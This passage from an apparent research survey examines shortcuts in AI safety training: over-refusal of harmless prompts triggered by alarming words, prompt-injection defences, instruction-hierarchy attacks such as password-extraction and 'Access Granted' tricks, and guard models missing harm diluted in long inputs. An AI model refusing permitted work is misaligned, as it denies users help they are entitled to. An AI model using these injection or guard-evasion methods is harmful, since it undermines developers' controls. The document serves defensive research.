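The problem appeared when *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and tested it as an *agent*, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. In AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 such tasks, the developer's system message gives general instructions, and the user's message then makes a request. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a file of the landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment.

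A model trained with every injection at the end of the input returned an empty response. It had not opened any file yet, so there was no untrusted data to ignore. But the user's request was in the same position as the training injections, after the instructions in the system message.

The researchers then changed the script to put 45% of the injections at the start of the data and 45% at the end. The remaining 10%, which had a fake answer, stayed at the end. The table compares the two versions with the undefended model. The upper rows show how well each model performed its task, and the last three show attack success rates.

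| Test | No defence | All at the end | Start or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| The same, under attack | 43.4% | 14.9% | 79.5% |
| WASP (web browsing) tasks completed | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 86.3% | 82.1% | 85.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 50.0% | 38.9% | 48.0% |
| Attacks on AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
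| Attacks on InjecAgent (tool use) | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Attacks on SEP | 99.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

On AgentDojo, the change raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 82 out of 97, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The WASP result is less certain, with 22 tasks completed instead of 18 out of 37. Attack success stayed low throughout, but the 0% on AgentDojo is weak evidence of resistance to attacks, because an agent that returns nothing can't carry out an attacker's instruction either.

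This is good evidence that the position of the injections in the training data caused the failure, since the two trained models differed only in that respect. But about 25 of the 69 points can't come from removing a shortcut that the defence had introduced, because the new model did much better than the undefended one. The undefended Llama often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept repeating its calls, and the training happened to reduce both problems. In three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered AgentDojo scores by one or two points.

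The gain also depended on the training responses. Both models in the table were trained on the undefended Llama's own responses. With the original SecAlign responses, moving the injections raised the AgentDojo score only from 6.2% to 15.5%, and MMLU barely changed. So the data had at least two faults, the position of the injections and the source of the responses, and correcting only one of them left the agent nearly useless.

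AgentDojo may also have been an unusually hard test for the end-only model. The researchers used a setting that repeats the user's request after the retrieved material, which puts a legitimate instruction where the injections were in training. Without the repetition, the model trained on both positions completed 79.4% of tasks.

### What two positions leave open

Randomising the position makes one shortcut fail on almost half of the training examples, but other wrong rules still fit all of them.

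| Rule | Fits end-only data? | Fits start-or-end data? | A user's request after a system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore instructions in the data | Yes | Yes | Obeyed |
| Ignore a later instruction at the end of the input | Yes | No | Ignored |
| Obey only the first instruction | Yes | Yes | Ignored |

An instruction at the start of the data still comes after the user's instruction, so the new training data never penalises a model for obeying only the first instruction it reads. The agent that completed 82 tasks can't have followed this rule strictly, since it obeyed users whose requests came after a system message, but the training data alone would not have guaranteed that. A weaker preference for early instructions could remain and show up in other layouts.

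The training data has no injections in the middle of a document. Chen and colleagues tested that position with about 11,000 news articles. Another model rewrote a harmless target command in 2 to 10 ways and worked the versions into the middle of each article. The attack succeeded on 52.9% of the articles with the undefended Llama and on none with the model trained on both positions. They didn't test the end-only model on these articles, so the result doesn't show that randomising the position helped. The original SecAlign had already defended against injections in the middle about as well as against those at the end.

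The tests cover legitimate instructions in unfamiliar places less thoroughly. People often paste in a long document and then ask their question, or make several unrelated requests in one message. Neither layout appears in the training data. Attacks that spread an instruction over several untrusted messages are also missing.

### Two questions in one prompt

Li and colleagues tested one of these layouts on earlier defences. They put two unrelated exam questions into a prompt, asked the model to answer both, and counted how often it failed to answer each one. They tested SecAlign and StruQ, an older method that also adds injections to the end of the data but uses SFT, which shows the model the correct response but no rejected one. The table shows how many MMLU questions went unanswered.

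| Model | Defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The StruQ-trained Llama answered 60% of first questions correctly, but only 5% of second questions. On GPQA, the four defended models left 4% to 14% of first questions unanswered, compared with 34% to 74% of second questions.

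Li and colleagues call these failures refusals, but they count any response without an extractable answer, including an empty one. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to respond as if the injected instruction weren't there, so many of the "refusals" may be silent omissions, though a user who asked two questions would still be missing an answer.

The figures for the undefended models may not be a fair comparison because, according to the appendix, they come from questions asked one at a time. The main text, however, describes giving both kinds of prompt to every model. A longer version of the test, with five questions in each of 173 prompts, helps with the comparison. The undefended Mistral answered at a steady rate throughout, while the StruQ version answered far less often from the second question on.

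The Llama 3 result is even harder to attribute to position, because the two questions were also in different fields. The system message contained the request to answer both questions, the user message contained the first question, and a separate field called "input" contained the second. Meta-SecAlign reserves a field with that name for untrusted data.

The 90% figure is evidence of a serious failure but doesn't establish its cause. The defences penalise a model for answering a question that it finds in the data. Here the system message had asked for the answer, so the model should have treated the second question as material for a legitimate task. A model that skipped it may have been applying its policy too broadly without using position at all. The format may also have been unfamiliar, because the original SecAlign used Llama 3's user message for data and had no "input" field. Its developers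 warned that performance could drop unpredictably in any other format.

The Mistral results are better evidence for a position shortcut. Both questions were in the same instruction block, yet the defended models skipped 62% and 90% of the second ones. SecAlign's format for Mistral may explain this, because it separates the instruction from the data with only a single space. Text is full of spaces, so the model had almost nothing but order to distinguish the trusted instruction, and little chance to learn the rule about data that the developers intended.

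A cleaner test would vary field and position independently, for example by placing one question in the data field before the trusted instruction. If the model still skipped whichever question came second, position would be the cause.

### Swapping the system and user messages

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined whether models can distinguish a developer's system message from a user's message. They first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data meant to teach it that system messages take priority. In their test, each system message set a limit, such as giving no specific investment advice, and the user asked for something beyond it. They then added to either the user's message or the system message a sentence telling the model to drop its limits.

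Before the fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the added sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. Afterwards, it refused 99.8% and 99.2%, respectively. A system message that sets a limit and then cancels it is contradictory, so it isn't clear how often the model should have refused. But the training nearly eliminated the difference between the two positions, and the model seems to have learned to react to the sentence itself regardless of where it came from.

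To rule out this kind of pattern matching, Wang and colleagues built a training set without attacks. Each of its roughly 2,300 examples paired one of 50 system instructions with a user message that could be read either as data or as a request. For example, the system message might ask the model to classify a question as calling for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user's message might be "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response is "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality.

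They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these examples and then tested it on attacks it had not seen in training. Under the system message, the model now had to guard a password. Some attacks tried to extract the system message, and others tried to make the model grant access. The table shows how often the model resisted these attacks.

| Training | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking | Gandalf Ignore | Gandalf Summarization |
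|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| Initial training set | 33% | 33% | 86% | 90% |
| With swapped examples added | 96% | 72% | 94% | 94% |

The initial training helped a great deal, but some very simple attacks still worked. In one, the user asked the model to check the grammar of the phrase "Access Granted" and repeat it if it was correct, and the model complied. Checking grammar resembled the tasks that appeared in system messages during training. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model was recognising instructions more by the type of task than by which message they were in.

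To check this, they swapped the system and user messages in their validation examples and left everything else unchanged. A model that follows the system message should then respond differently, because a different text has authority. Their model's responses stayed largely the same, which is direct evidence that the type of task determined which instruction it followed.

The remedy was to add swapped examples to the training set, with responses that followed the new system message and ignored the user message. The model now had to obey an instruction such as "classify this question" in some examples and ignore it in others. Resistance to TensorTrust extraction rose from 33% to 96%, and resistance to hijacking from 33% to 72%. The additions also made the training set larger, which may account for some of the gain.

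Later datasets include the swap by design. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes one based on 99 text-processing instructions, each with a Python program that carries it out. One instruction goes in the system message and another in the user message, and each applies to the whole of the other message. The programs compute the preferred and rejected responses, so no model has to write them. Filtering leaves 9,544 of the 99 × 98 = 9,702 ordered pairs, and every remaining pair also appears with the roles reversed. The correct response therefore follows each instruction exactly as often as it ignores it, so the type of task doesn't indicate which instruction has authority.

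Another check keeps the roles the same but removes the conflict between them. *IH-Challenge* (2026) changes the system's instruction so that it permits what the user asks for, such as revealing a PIN. A model that has learned to refuse that type of request will still refuse. The fine-tuned model, GPT-5-Mini-R, did significantly better on this test than the model it started from. But its training had included similar examples, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar tasks.

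### Closeness to the start of the text

Swapping the contents removes task type as a cue but does not remove order, since the system message still comes first. Wang and colleagues found that their model had come to depend on this order. In their training and test data up to that point, the system message had contained only the key instruction, so that instruction was always near the beginning of the text. Real system messages often start with something else, such as background information or "You are an AI assistant".

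A few general sentences like that made the model much worse at resisting attacks when they came before the key instruction, but did much less damage when they came after it. The added text was harmless and the key instruction was still in the system message, so a model that had learned to recognise system messages should have handled either arrangement.

They then looked at one type of attack in detail. The system message asked whether the user's text contained a certain password, and the model was supposed to answer "Yes" or "No". The user's text tried to make the model begin its response with another word. The researchers could therefore compare the model's scores for the three possible first words instead of judging a whole response. Before they inserted anything, the model always answered correctly. After the first insertion, it was right less than half the time, and further sentences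 lowered its accuracy more gradually.

The inserted sentences add meaning as well as distance, and either could have caused this result. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced them with empty tokens, such as line breaks. The attack word's score still rose as the key instruction moved further from the start.

The model receives each token with a *position ID*, a number that indicates the token's place in the sequence: 0, 1, 2 and so on. In their last intervention, the researchers raised the position IDs of the key instruction, as if it came later, and kept the words the same. As the IDs increased, the model gradually stopped treating the system message as an instruction. This isolates position far better than adding a question or a sentence does, and it shows that the model was using distance from the start to decide what to obey.

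It is less certain that the training data created this habit. The data clearly had some influence, because adding training examples with filler before the key instruction reduced the problem. But the habit may have built on a tendency the model already had from pre-training. Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models are good at marking the first tokens of a text and have seen far fewer examples of the markers that separate system and user messages.

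*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) also supports this suggestion. Ye and colleagues trained probes to detect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They wrapped identical web text in the markers for each role, so the probes could not tell the roles apart by subject or style. The later a token came in the text, the less the model's activations represented it as part of a system message, and inserting real system markers made no difference. Ye and colleagues suggest this explains why long system messages lose their influence. The probes measure how the model represents text, which doesn't by itself establish what the model will obey, but the pattern matches the one in Wang and colleagues' interventions.

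Models therefore learned similar shortcuts based on position, treating the last text as untrusted in SecAlign and the first text as trusted in the system-message experiments. Either rule works on data in which the trusted instruction always comes before the untrusted text.

### Widening the gap between roles

Wang and colleagues think that a developer who adds examples to counter each new shortcut will never finish, since every new training set may contain another unnoticed cue. They propose making the difference between roles easier to learn, so that the model is less likely to rely on other cues.

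Their method, *position-enhanced fine-tuning* (PFT), changes the position IDs during both training and use. If the last token of the system message has position ID k, the first token of the user's message would normally have k + 1. PFT adds a fixed gap d, making it k + 1 + d, and continues counting from there. With a gap of 512, a system message that ends at 40 is followed by a user message that starts at 553. The tokens within each message stay in order, so the model can still read them normally. The researchers tried gaps from 64 to 1,024 and used validation data to choose 512 for Llama and 256 for Google's Gemma.

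On the initial training set, without swapped examples, PFT improved Llama's resistance to TensorTrust extraction from 33% to 62%. Its resistance to hijacking rose only from 33% to 37%, and its resistance to one of the two Gandalf sets fell from 90% to 85%. Gemma's resistance rose from 70% to 92% on extraction and from 37% to 50% on hijacking. Giving the models trainable role markers instead had little effect on either. For Llama, the swapped examples worked much better than PFT against the task-type shortcut, with 96% resistance to extraction and 72% to hijacking.

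PFT was more useful against the shortcut based on closeness to the start. With the swapped examples included in training, Llama and Gemma both resisted every attack set better after PFT than after ordinary fine-tuning when the researchers inserted sentences before the key instruction. PFT did little harm to performance on ordinary inputs. Llama's accuracy at checking genuine password attempts was 96% to 97%, compared with 98% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its responses to general instructions differed no more from the original model's than they did after ordinary fine-tuning.

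The model can still use position under PFT, because the gap is a position cue. PFT replaces distance from the start, which changes whenever a developer writes a longer system message, with a jump in the numbering that always falls between the two roles. An attacker who controls only the user's text can't move that jump. But the protection requires the software that runs the model to apply the same numbering as in training, and a developer who reaches the model through another company's service usually can't arrange that.

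## Filler, joins and length in stitched inputs

The filler, joins and length of a stitched example can become cues, just as the position of the request can. But even a guard model that doesn't rely on these cues can miss a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless words, so missing harm in a long document doesn't by itself show that a model learned a shortcut.

### How the LongSafety training set is assembled

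The LongSafety training set by Huang and colleagues combines eight tasks. In each, the model learns to reproduce a response that the developers considered safe.

| Task | What the model has to respond to | Surrounding text |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMTLong | A conversation that raises a safety issue | 10 to 30 unrelated chats before it |
| KeywordRAG | A question that invites a false or unsafe answer | Wikipedia introductions for its keywords |
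| LawQA | A real legal question | Web pages that the question linked to |
| MedicalQuiz | A medical exam question | A chapter from a medical reference book |
| PoliticallyIncorrect | A request to attack a political topic | The Wikipedia entry on that topic |
| HarmfulNIAH | A question about a harmful statement | A long text with the statement inserted |
| CountingCrimes | A question about which statements are harmful | A long text with harmful and moral statements inserted |
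| ManyShotJailbreak | The last turn of a conversation | 10 to 200 conversations with bad responses before it |

Some safe responses are answers rather than refusals. In LawQA the safe response is the answer that got the most likes, and in MedicalQuiz it is the answer to the exam question, so a model that refused everything that looked stitched would fit this data badly. A narrower rule could still fit. In SafeMTLong, for example, the conversation after the unrelated chats always raises a safety issue, so a model could predict the issue from the run of unrelated chats alone.

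To compare their data with other safety datasets, Huang and colleagues mixed each dataset in equal parts with LongAlign, a set of ordinary instructions about long texts. A model trained on one of these mixtures could use several cues to tell the safety half from the ordinary half.

| Cue | In the safety half | Did they test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filler source | Wikipedia introductions, one medical book, unrelated chats | No |
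| Joins | Sudden changes of subject between chats or around an inserted statement | No |
| Position | Last in two tasks, varied in steps of 5% of the text in two others | No |
| Task wording | Similar questions throughout a task | Partly, with new tasks |
| Length | 4,000 to 100,000 tokens in the insertion tasks | Partly, with short and longer versions |

Judging from how the dataset's scripts work, a model could use these cues. Huang and colleagues never trained a model on the same requests with different filler, smoother joins or another order, so their results don't show whether any model does use them.

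### Training without the long documents

They did train models on a short version of the dataset, with the same questions and responses but no surrounding text. They then tested the models on LongSafetyBench, their own set of about 1,000 multiple-choice questions about long texts, and scored each model by the percentage of questions on which it chose the safe response. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are older safety datasets with much shorter texts.

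| Safety data, mixed with LongAlign | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| LongSafety training set, short version | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| LongSafety training set, full version | 54.5% | 63.7% |

The short version produced more than 60% of the gain in both models, and no filler cue can explain that part. The documents added another four or five points, which is only about two standard errors on a test of this size. Those points could come from practice at finding a problem in a long text, or from learning what a stitched text looks like. The control can't separate these two explanations, because adding the documents introduces both long texts and stitching.

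A result on short prompts makes the filler explanation less likely. On SALAD-Bench's set of disguised harmful questions, the full version raised Llama's safety score from 5.9% to 33.7%, while the short version raised it only to 13.8%. Qwen's results were similar. These questions don't come with long documents, so merely learning to recognise long filler would not have raised a model's score. But the disguises do surround a harmful question with other text, and the models may have learned from the long examples to ignore it.

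Huang and colleagues also trained six models on the safety examples without LongAlign. Five of LongSafetyBench's ten tasks appear in the training data. On average, the models gained 1.3 points on those tasks and 11.9 on the five new ones. If the models had mostly learned the wording and layout of the training tasks, they should have improved more on those tasks. Two of the new tasks involve questions about a complete crime novel, which has no joins or filler. All six models improved by between 5 and 17 points on the group made up of those two tasks and ManyShotJailbreak. The models also improved on inputs of 128,000 tokens, four times the maximum length used in training, though one gained only 1.4 points.

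The models were not tested on harmless requests in the same kind of stitched document. They could still answer ordinary questions about long texts, so they hadn't learned to refuse long inputs in general. But those texts came from other benchmarks and used different filler, so a model could answer those questions and still refuse a harmless one that follows twenty unrelated chats.

### Dilution

*Dilution* is a loss of detection that happens because harmful text makes up a smaller share of the input. It can occur even in a model that has learned no shortcut.

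Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three open chatbots numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were harmful. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200. The models found fewer of the harmful sentences as the lists grew. The harmful and harmless sentences in each list came from the same dataset of online posts, so a difference in source can't explain the decline. The lists were random and their sentences were unconnected, which may make the task easier than finding harm in a real conversation.

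*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured dilution in guard models. Its benchmark, SafetyNIAH (for "safety needle in a haystack"), takes labelled prompts and responses from 17 existing safety benchmarks. A script surrounds each text with Wikipedia passages until the whole input is between 256 and 32,768 words long, and places the text at one of five positions. The researchers had already discarded any passage flagged by at least one of several guards. The filler is therefore harmless as far as those guards can detect, and the correct label for the whole input is still the label of the original text.

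As a control, they repeated each unsafe text until it reached the same length, which made the input long without diluting the unsafe content. The table shows *unsafe recall*, the share of unsafe inputs that the guards flagged.

| Rest of the input | 256 words | 32,768 words | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| The same unsafe text repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

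The averages cover 15 guard configurations, because some models have both a strict and a loose setting. Accuracy on safe inputs fell by only 1.3 points on average, so length mostly pushed the guards towards answering "safe". Length alone accounts for about 18 points of the drop in unsafe recall, and Chen and colleagues attribute most of the rest to dilution. The guards varied widely. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost 15 points and WildGuard lost 86, although many of WildGuard's responses to the longest inputs were not valid verdicts.

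One weakness of the control is that repeating the unsafe text removes the Wikipedia passages and the joins around them as well as the dilution. A guard that had learned to treat encyclopaedic prose as a sign of safety would show the same pattern, with a large drop when Wikipedia passages surround the unsafe text and a small one when the unsafe text is repeated.

Chen and colleagues ran tests with other filler that help separate these explanations. They placed 800 texts in real chat conversations, code and Chinese Wikipedia, and tested six guards on them.

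| Filler | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% |
| Code | 83.7% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% |

Recall fell by at least 33 points with every filler, which dilution can explain but a learned association with English encyclopaedia articles can't. With the same unsafe texts, recall at the longest length still varied by 22 points depending on the type of filler. The guards may have learned from their training data that ordinary chat is usually harmless, or an English request may stand out more from code than from a conversation. The experiment didn't change the training data, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

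The subject of the filler mattered less. Guards' detection of harm was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher, depending on the length, when the Wikipedia passages were on a related subject. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that relevant context could make chatbots' responses less safe, using a benchmark that is also called *LongSafety* but is separate from the training set. The two results are compatible, because a document about a dangerous subject can help a guard detect harm and also give a chatbot material for a harmful answer.

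### What happens to the model's attention

A guard gives its verdict after reading the last token of the input, by combining information from all the earlier tokens using *attention* weights, which add up to 1. Filler tokens take some of that weight, even if each one gets very little.

Suppose a guard gives each of a request's 100 tokens 20 times as much weight as a filler token. With 200 filler tokens, the request gets 2,000 of 2,200 units, or 91% of the attention. With 40,000 filler tokens, it gets 2,000 of 42,000, or about 5%. Each request token still gets 20 times the weight of a filler token, but most of the input to the verdict now comes from the filler.

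Chen and colleagues measured this in six guards. As the inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention on the unsafe text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The inputs were 128 times longer, so the guards offset much of the dilution. The gap between their scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also narrowed, and sometimes "safe" scored higher. In the repetition control, attention on the unsafe text rose, and the gap in scores showed no general decline.

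These measurements are correlations, so the researchers also intervened. On inputs of roughly 8,000 words or more, the six guards flagged 47.8% of the unsafe texts. When the researchers hid all the filler, the guards flagged 70.2%. When they showed an equal amount of filler instead of the unsafe text, the guards flagged 24.0%. Shortening the input helps only if the harmful part remains. The 24.0% is harder to explain, because the unsafe text was hidden. Traces of it may have remained in the activations of other tokens, or the masking may have produced inputs that the guards handled badly.

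A second intervention directly increased attention to the unsafe text. A language model has many *attention heads*, each with its own set of weights, and in every guard a few heads concentrated on the unsafe text at all lengths. Multiplying those heads' attention to it by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads did not help. This is good evidence that attention contributes to the failure, but the gain was much smaller than the 22 points from hiding the filler, so weak attention in those heads explains only part of it.

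### Checking a long text in pieces

If dilution is the problem, a guard should do better when it reads a long input in small pieces. *Chunked detection* splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each and flags the whole input if any piece is flagged. Chen and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines the share of unsafe inputs that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. With 256-word pieces, the six guards' average F1 on the longest inputs rose from 40.2 to 78.1. On inputs that were only 256 words long, no piece size helped.

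The method needs no retraining, but each piece it checks is another chance for a false alarm. A text of 32,768 words has 128 pieces of 256 words. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, it would flag 72% of harmless documents of that length (1 − 0.99^128). F1 on SafetyNIAH is a poor measure of this problem because 58% of the inputs are unsafe. In ordinary traffic, where nearly every document is harmless, most flags could be wrong.

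Chunking can also separate parts of a text that are harmful only in combination. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) showed that chatbots are much less likely to refuse when they have to infer a harmful goal from scattered information. A guard that reads each chunk separately cannot make that inference.

Success with chunking doesn't prove that dilution caused the original failure. Splitting a document leaves some pieces with little or no filler, so it would also help a guard that had learned to trust a particular kind of filler.

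### Averages and maximums in the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* provides the clearest case of dilution without a learned filler cue. Google's researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short inputs and conversations for most of the probes. They then tested them on requests surrounded by whole code repositories. The harmless test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probes trained only on short inputs and conversations couldn't have learned a shortcut from long stitched examples, because their training data contained none.

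A simple probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. If a request has m tokens that score s, and the other tokens in an input of n tokens score b, the average is

(m·s + (n − m)·b) / n

Suppose a probe flags an input when its average token score is above 0, and that the request has 100 tokens that score 5 while all other tokens score −1. In an input of 200 tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags it. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the request barely changes the average, which is about −0.999, and the probe doesn't flag it.

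Taking the maximum avoids this, because one high-scoring token is enough to trigger the probe, however much filler surrounds it. But every additional token increases the chance that harmless text will score highly. The researchers compromised by taking a weighted average over each run of 10 neighbouring tokens and using the highest average. A single odd token then matters less, but a short request can still trigger the probe.

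| How the probe combines tokens | Long inputs in training? | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | No | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted average | Yes | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest 10-token average | No | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, one version | No | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest single tokens, another version | No | 0.0% | 82.1% |

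A better way of combining the scores did nearly as well as training on long inputs, which took 22 times as much compute. But the last two rows show that taking the maximum score isn't enough on its own. The probe in the last row missed no attacks because it flagged almost everything.

The test inputs may also contain construction artifacts. The researchers built the harmless inputs by having Gemini name code repositories related to each request, and used a similar method for the attacks. The filler around an attack may therefore contain more security code than the filler around an ordinary programming request. Some attacks also appeared before the last repository, while the harmless requests appeared only at the start or end. A probe could have detected some attacks from the filler, and a probe trained on inputs built the same way could have learned to do so.

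### Where harm is easiest to find

Language models often use information at the start or end of a long text better than information in the middle, a pattern known as *lost in the middle*. Chen and colleagues found it in guards. In prompts of about 16,000 words, the guards caught 31 percentage points more of the unsafe texts at the two ends than at the three positions in between. In a chatbot's responses, the gap was 18 points, and the start was the best position at every length. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's experiment, Llama 3 also did best with harmful sentences in the first third of the list, but did worst with them in the last third.

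The evidence for chatbots is less consistent. Lu and colleagues report that position matters, but they support this with two example cases in an appendix, not a measured rate. Fu and colleagues tested 15 chatbots and found little sign of the lost-in-the-middle pattern when they varied the position of their scattered information. These findings could both be true, since position can change the outcome in particular cases and still make little difference on average. Fu and colleagues' measurements are better evidence of how large the effect usually is in that kind of task, but they provide little evidence about guards, which have to label a text, not act on its contents.

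Length also affected the chatbots much less when a book contained a complete harmful request. On average, the models Fu and colleagues tested avoided fully carrying out the request 100% of the time without the book, 96% of the time in 16,000 tokens of text and 95% in 64,000, though Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%. Some of the safe outcomes may have occurred because the model failed to find the request. In a test with harmless requests, GPT-oss-20b recovered 95% without the book but only 75% when they were hidden in the same way in the longest text.

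None of these studies shows that training data caused the position effects. Huang and colleagues varied the depth of their inserted statements, but they didn't train a second model with the statements in a fixed place. None of the studies made a comparison like the one Meta-SecAlign made by randomising the position of injections.

### An experiment on filler style

These experiments also provide no direct evidence that a model learns to treat the style of filler as a sign of harm or safety. The LongSafety training set contains distinctive filler, and guards respond differently to different kinds of filler. Testing for a link between these two findings would require changing the filler in the training data while keeping the requests the same.

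Such an experiment could use encyclopaedia articles and news reports as the two kinds of filler:

1. Collect harmful and harmless requests that are similar in wording and length. Set some aside for testing.
2. Train one copy of a guard with every harmful request in news reports and every harmless one in encyclopaedia articles.
3. Train a second copy with the filler swapped, and a third with each kind of filler used equally often for both kinds of request.
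4. Keep the position of the request, the joins and the total length the same in all three training sets.
5. Test each copy on new requests in both kinds of filler, on filler with no request in it, and on requests without filler.

The harmless test requests would be the most informative. Suppose the first copy flags 30% of those placed in news reports and 5% of those placed in encyclopaedia articles, while the second flags 8% and 20%. Compared with encyclopaedia articles, news reports raise the flagging rate by 25 points in the first copy and lower it by 12 in the second. Half the difference between those effects, 18.5 points, is what the copies learned from the pairing of filler and harm in the training data. Half their sum, 6.5 points, is the copies' shared tendency to flag requests in news reports regardless of that pairing.

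If dilution were the cause instead, all three copies would miss more harmful requests as the filler grew, whichever kind it was, and there would be no reason to expect them to flag harmless requests more often in one kind than in the other. The filler-only inputs provide a second check, since a guard that flags news reports that contain no request can't be responding to a request.

The same design would work for joins, with abrupt changes of subject in one half of the data and linking sentences in the other, or for length, with short and long documents. The design should also include training sets in which the filler matches the label only 75% or 95% of the time, because the match is unlikely to be perfect in a real dataset that combines several tasks, such as the LongSafety training set.

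## Words and sentence frames shared with harmful requests

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless, even when the request contains no filler. In "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?", only the word "fake" makes the request deceptive. The rest is a polite opening and an ordinary task. Training a model to refuse the whole request also teaches it to associate those harmless parts with refusal, so it may later refuse to help with a genuine testimonial video. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls the harmless parts *refusal triggers*.

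### Tests made of alarming words

XSTest (2023), an early test of over-refusal, has 250 handwritten harmless prompts that look dangerous, along with harmful prompts in similar wording. A typical harmless prompt is "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. OR-Bench (2024) has about 80,000 prompts. A language model wrote them from toxic seed words, and several other models checked that they were harmless. Its hard subset has 1,319 prompts that even strong models tend to refuse.

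Over-refusal rates still vary widely between models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models, most of them from older generations, and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. These rates were almost uncorrelated with how often the models carried out harmful requests (r = −0.03). The model that refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts still produced unsafe responses to 11.70% of the harmful ones.

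How often newer commercial models refuse harmless requests depends on the subject. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology research prompts in 55 of 60 attempts, though the test used only 12 prompts, each asked five times. A developer might also want that much caution in biology. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

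### Swapping one word

A refusal rate doesn't show which part of a prompt caused the refusals. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested the effect of individual words on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. For prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset that a model refused, they used the model's activations to find the word that pushed it most towards refusal, then replaced that word with a synonym not associated with harm. This lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that barely affected the activations changed them by at most 2 points.

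This is direct evidence that the models use individual words as cues. The evidence about sentence frames is weaker. In 57 prompts, the part that mattered most was a phrase, such as "what steps" or "without getting caught", and deleting it lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points. But deleting a phrase changes the request. "What steps" could introduce almost any question, while "without getting caught" indicates something about the person's intentions, and the result combines both kinds of phrase.

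Adding an alarming word can also change what a prompt means. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that one model almost never refused and added one of ten words that strongly shifted its activations towards refusal. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words. However, in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have misread an odd prompt rather than reacted to the word regardless of meaning.

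The researchers scored 71,583 words for one model and made similar rankings for the other seven. The rankings agreed only moderately, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. Differences in the models' safety data or in the rest of their training data could explain the disagreement. The researchers didn't retrain any models, so the experiment doesn't show where the sensitivity to particular words came from.

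### From harmful requests to refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues did train models, and tested them on harmless versions of the harmful training requests. They made each version in three steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, lists the harmless events in a harmful request.
2. It rewrites the request to remove the harmful content and keep those events.
3. GPT-4o then receives the rewritten request as an ordinary prompt. If it refuses, the process starts again.

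One training request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. The trigger made from it asks how to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". The method may thus add reassuring words as well as remove harmful ones.

GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 keeps every object and action but may use different words. Level 2 may drop one object or action, and Level 3 may drop any number of them. At Level 3, the filing-cabinet request became "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

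Training minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

α · (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests with helpful answers)

When α was 1, the models trained only on refusals and refused nearly all of the triggers, but this result is hard to interpret because they might have refused anything. The more informative setting is α = 0.2, with harmless requests from Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions. The table shows how often two models refused the triggers before and after this training. The Llama 3 model had already been modified to stop refusing. The Llama 2 model's training responses began with a few compliant words before the refusal, to teach it to refuse even after starting to comply.

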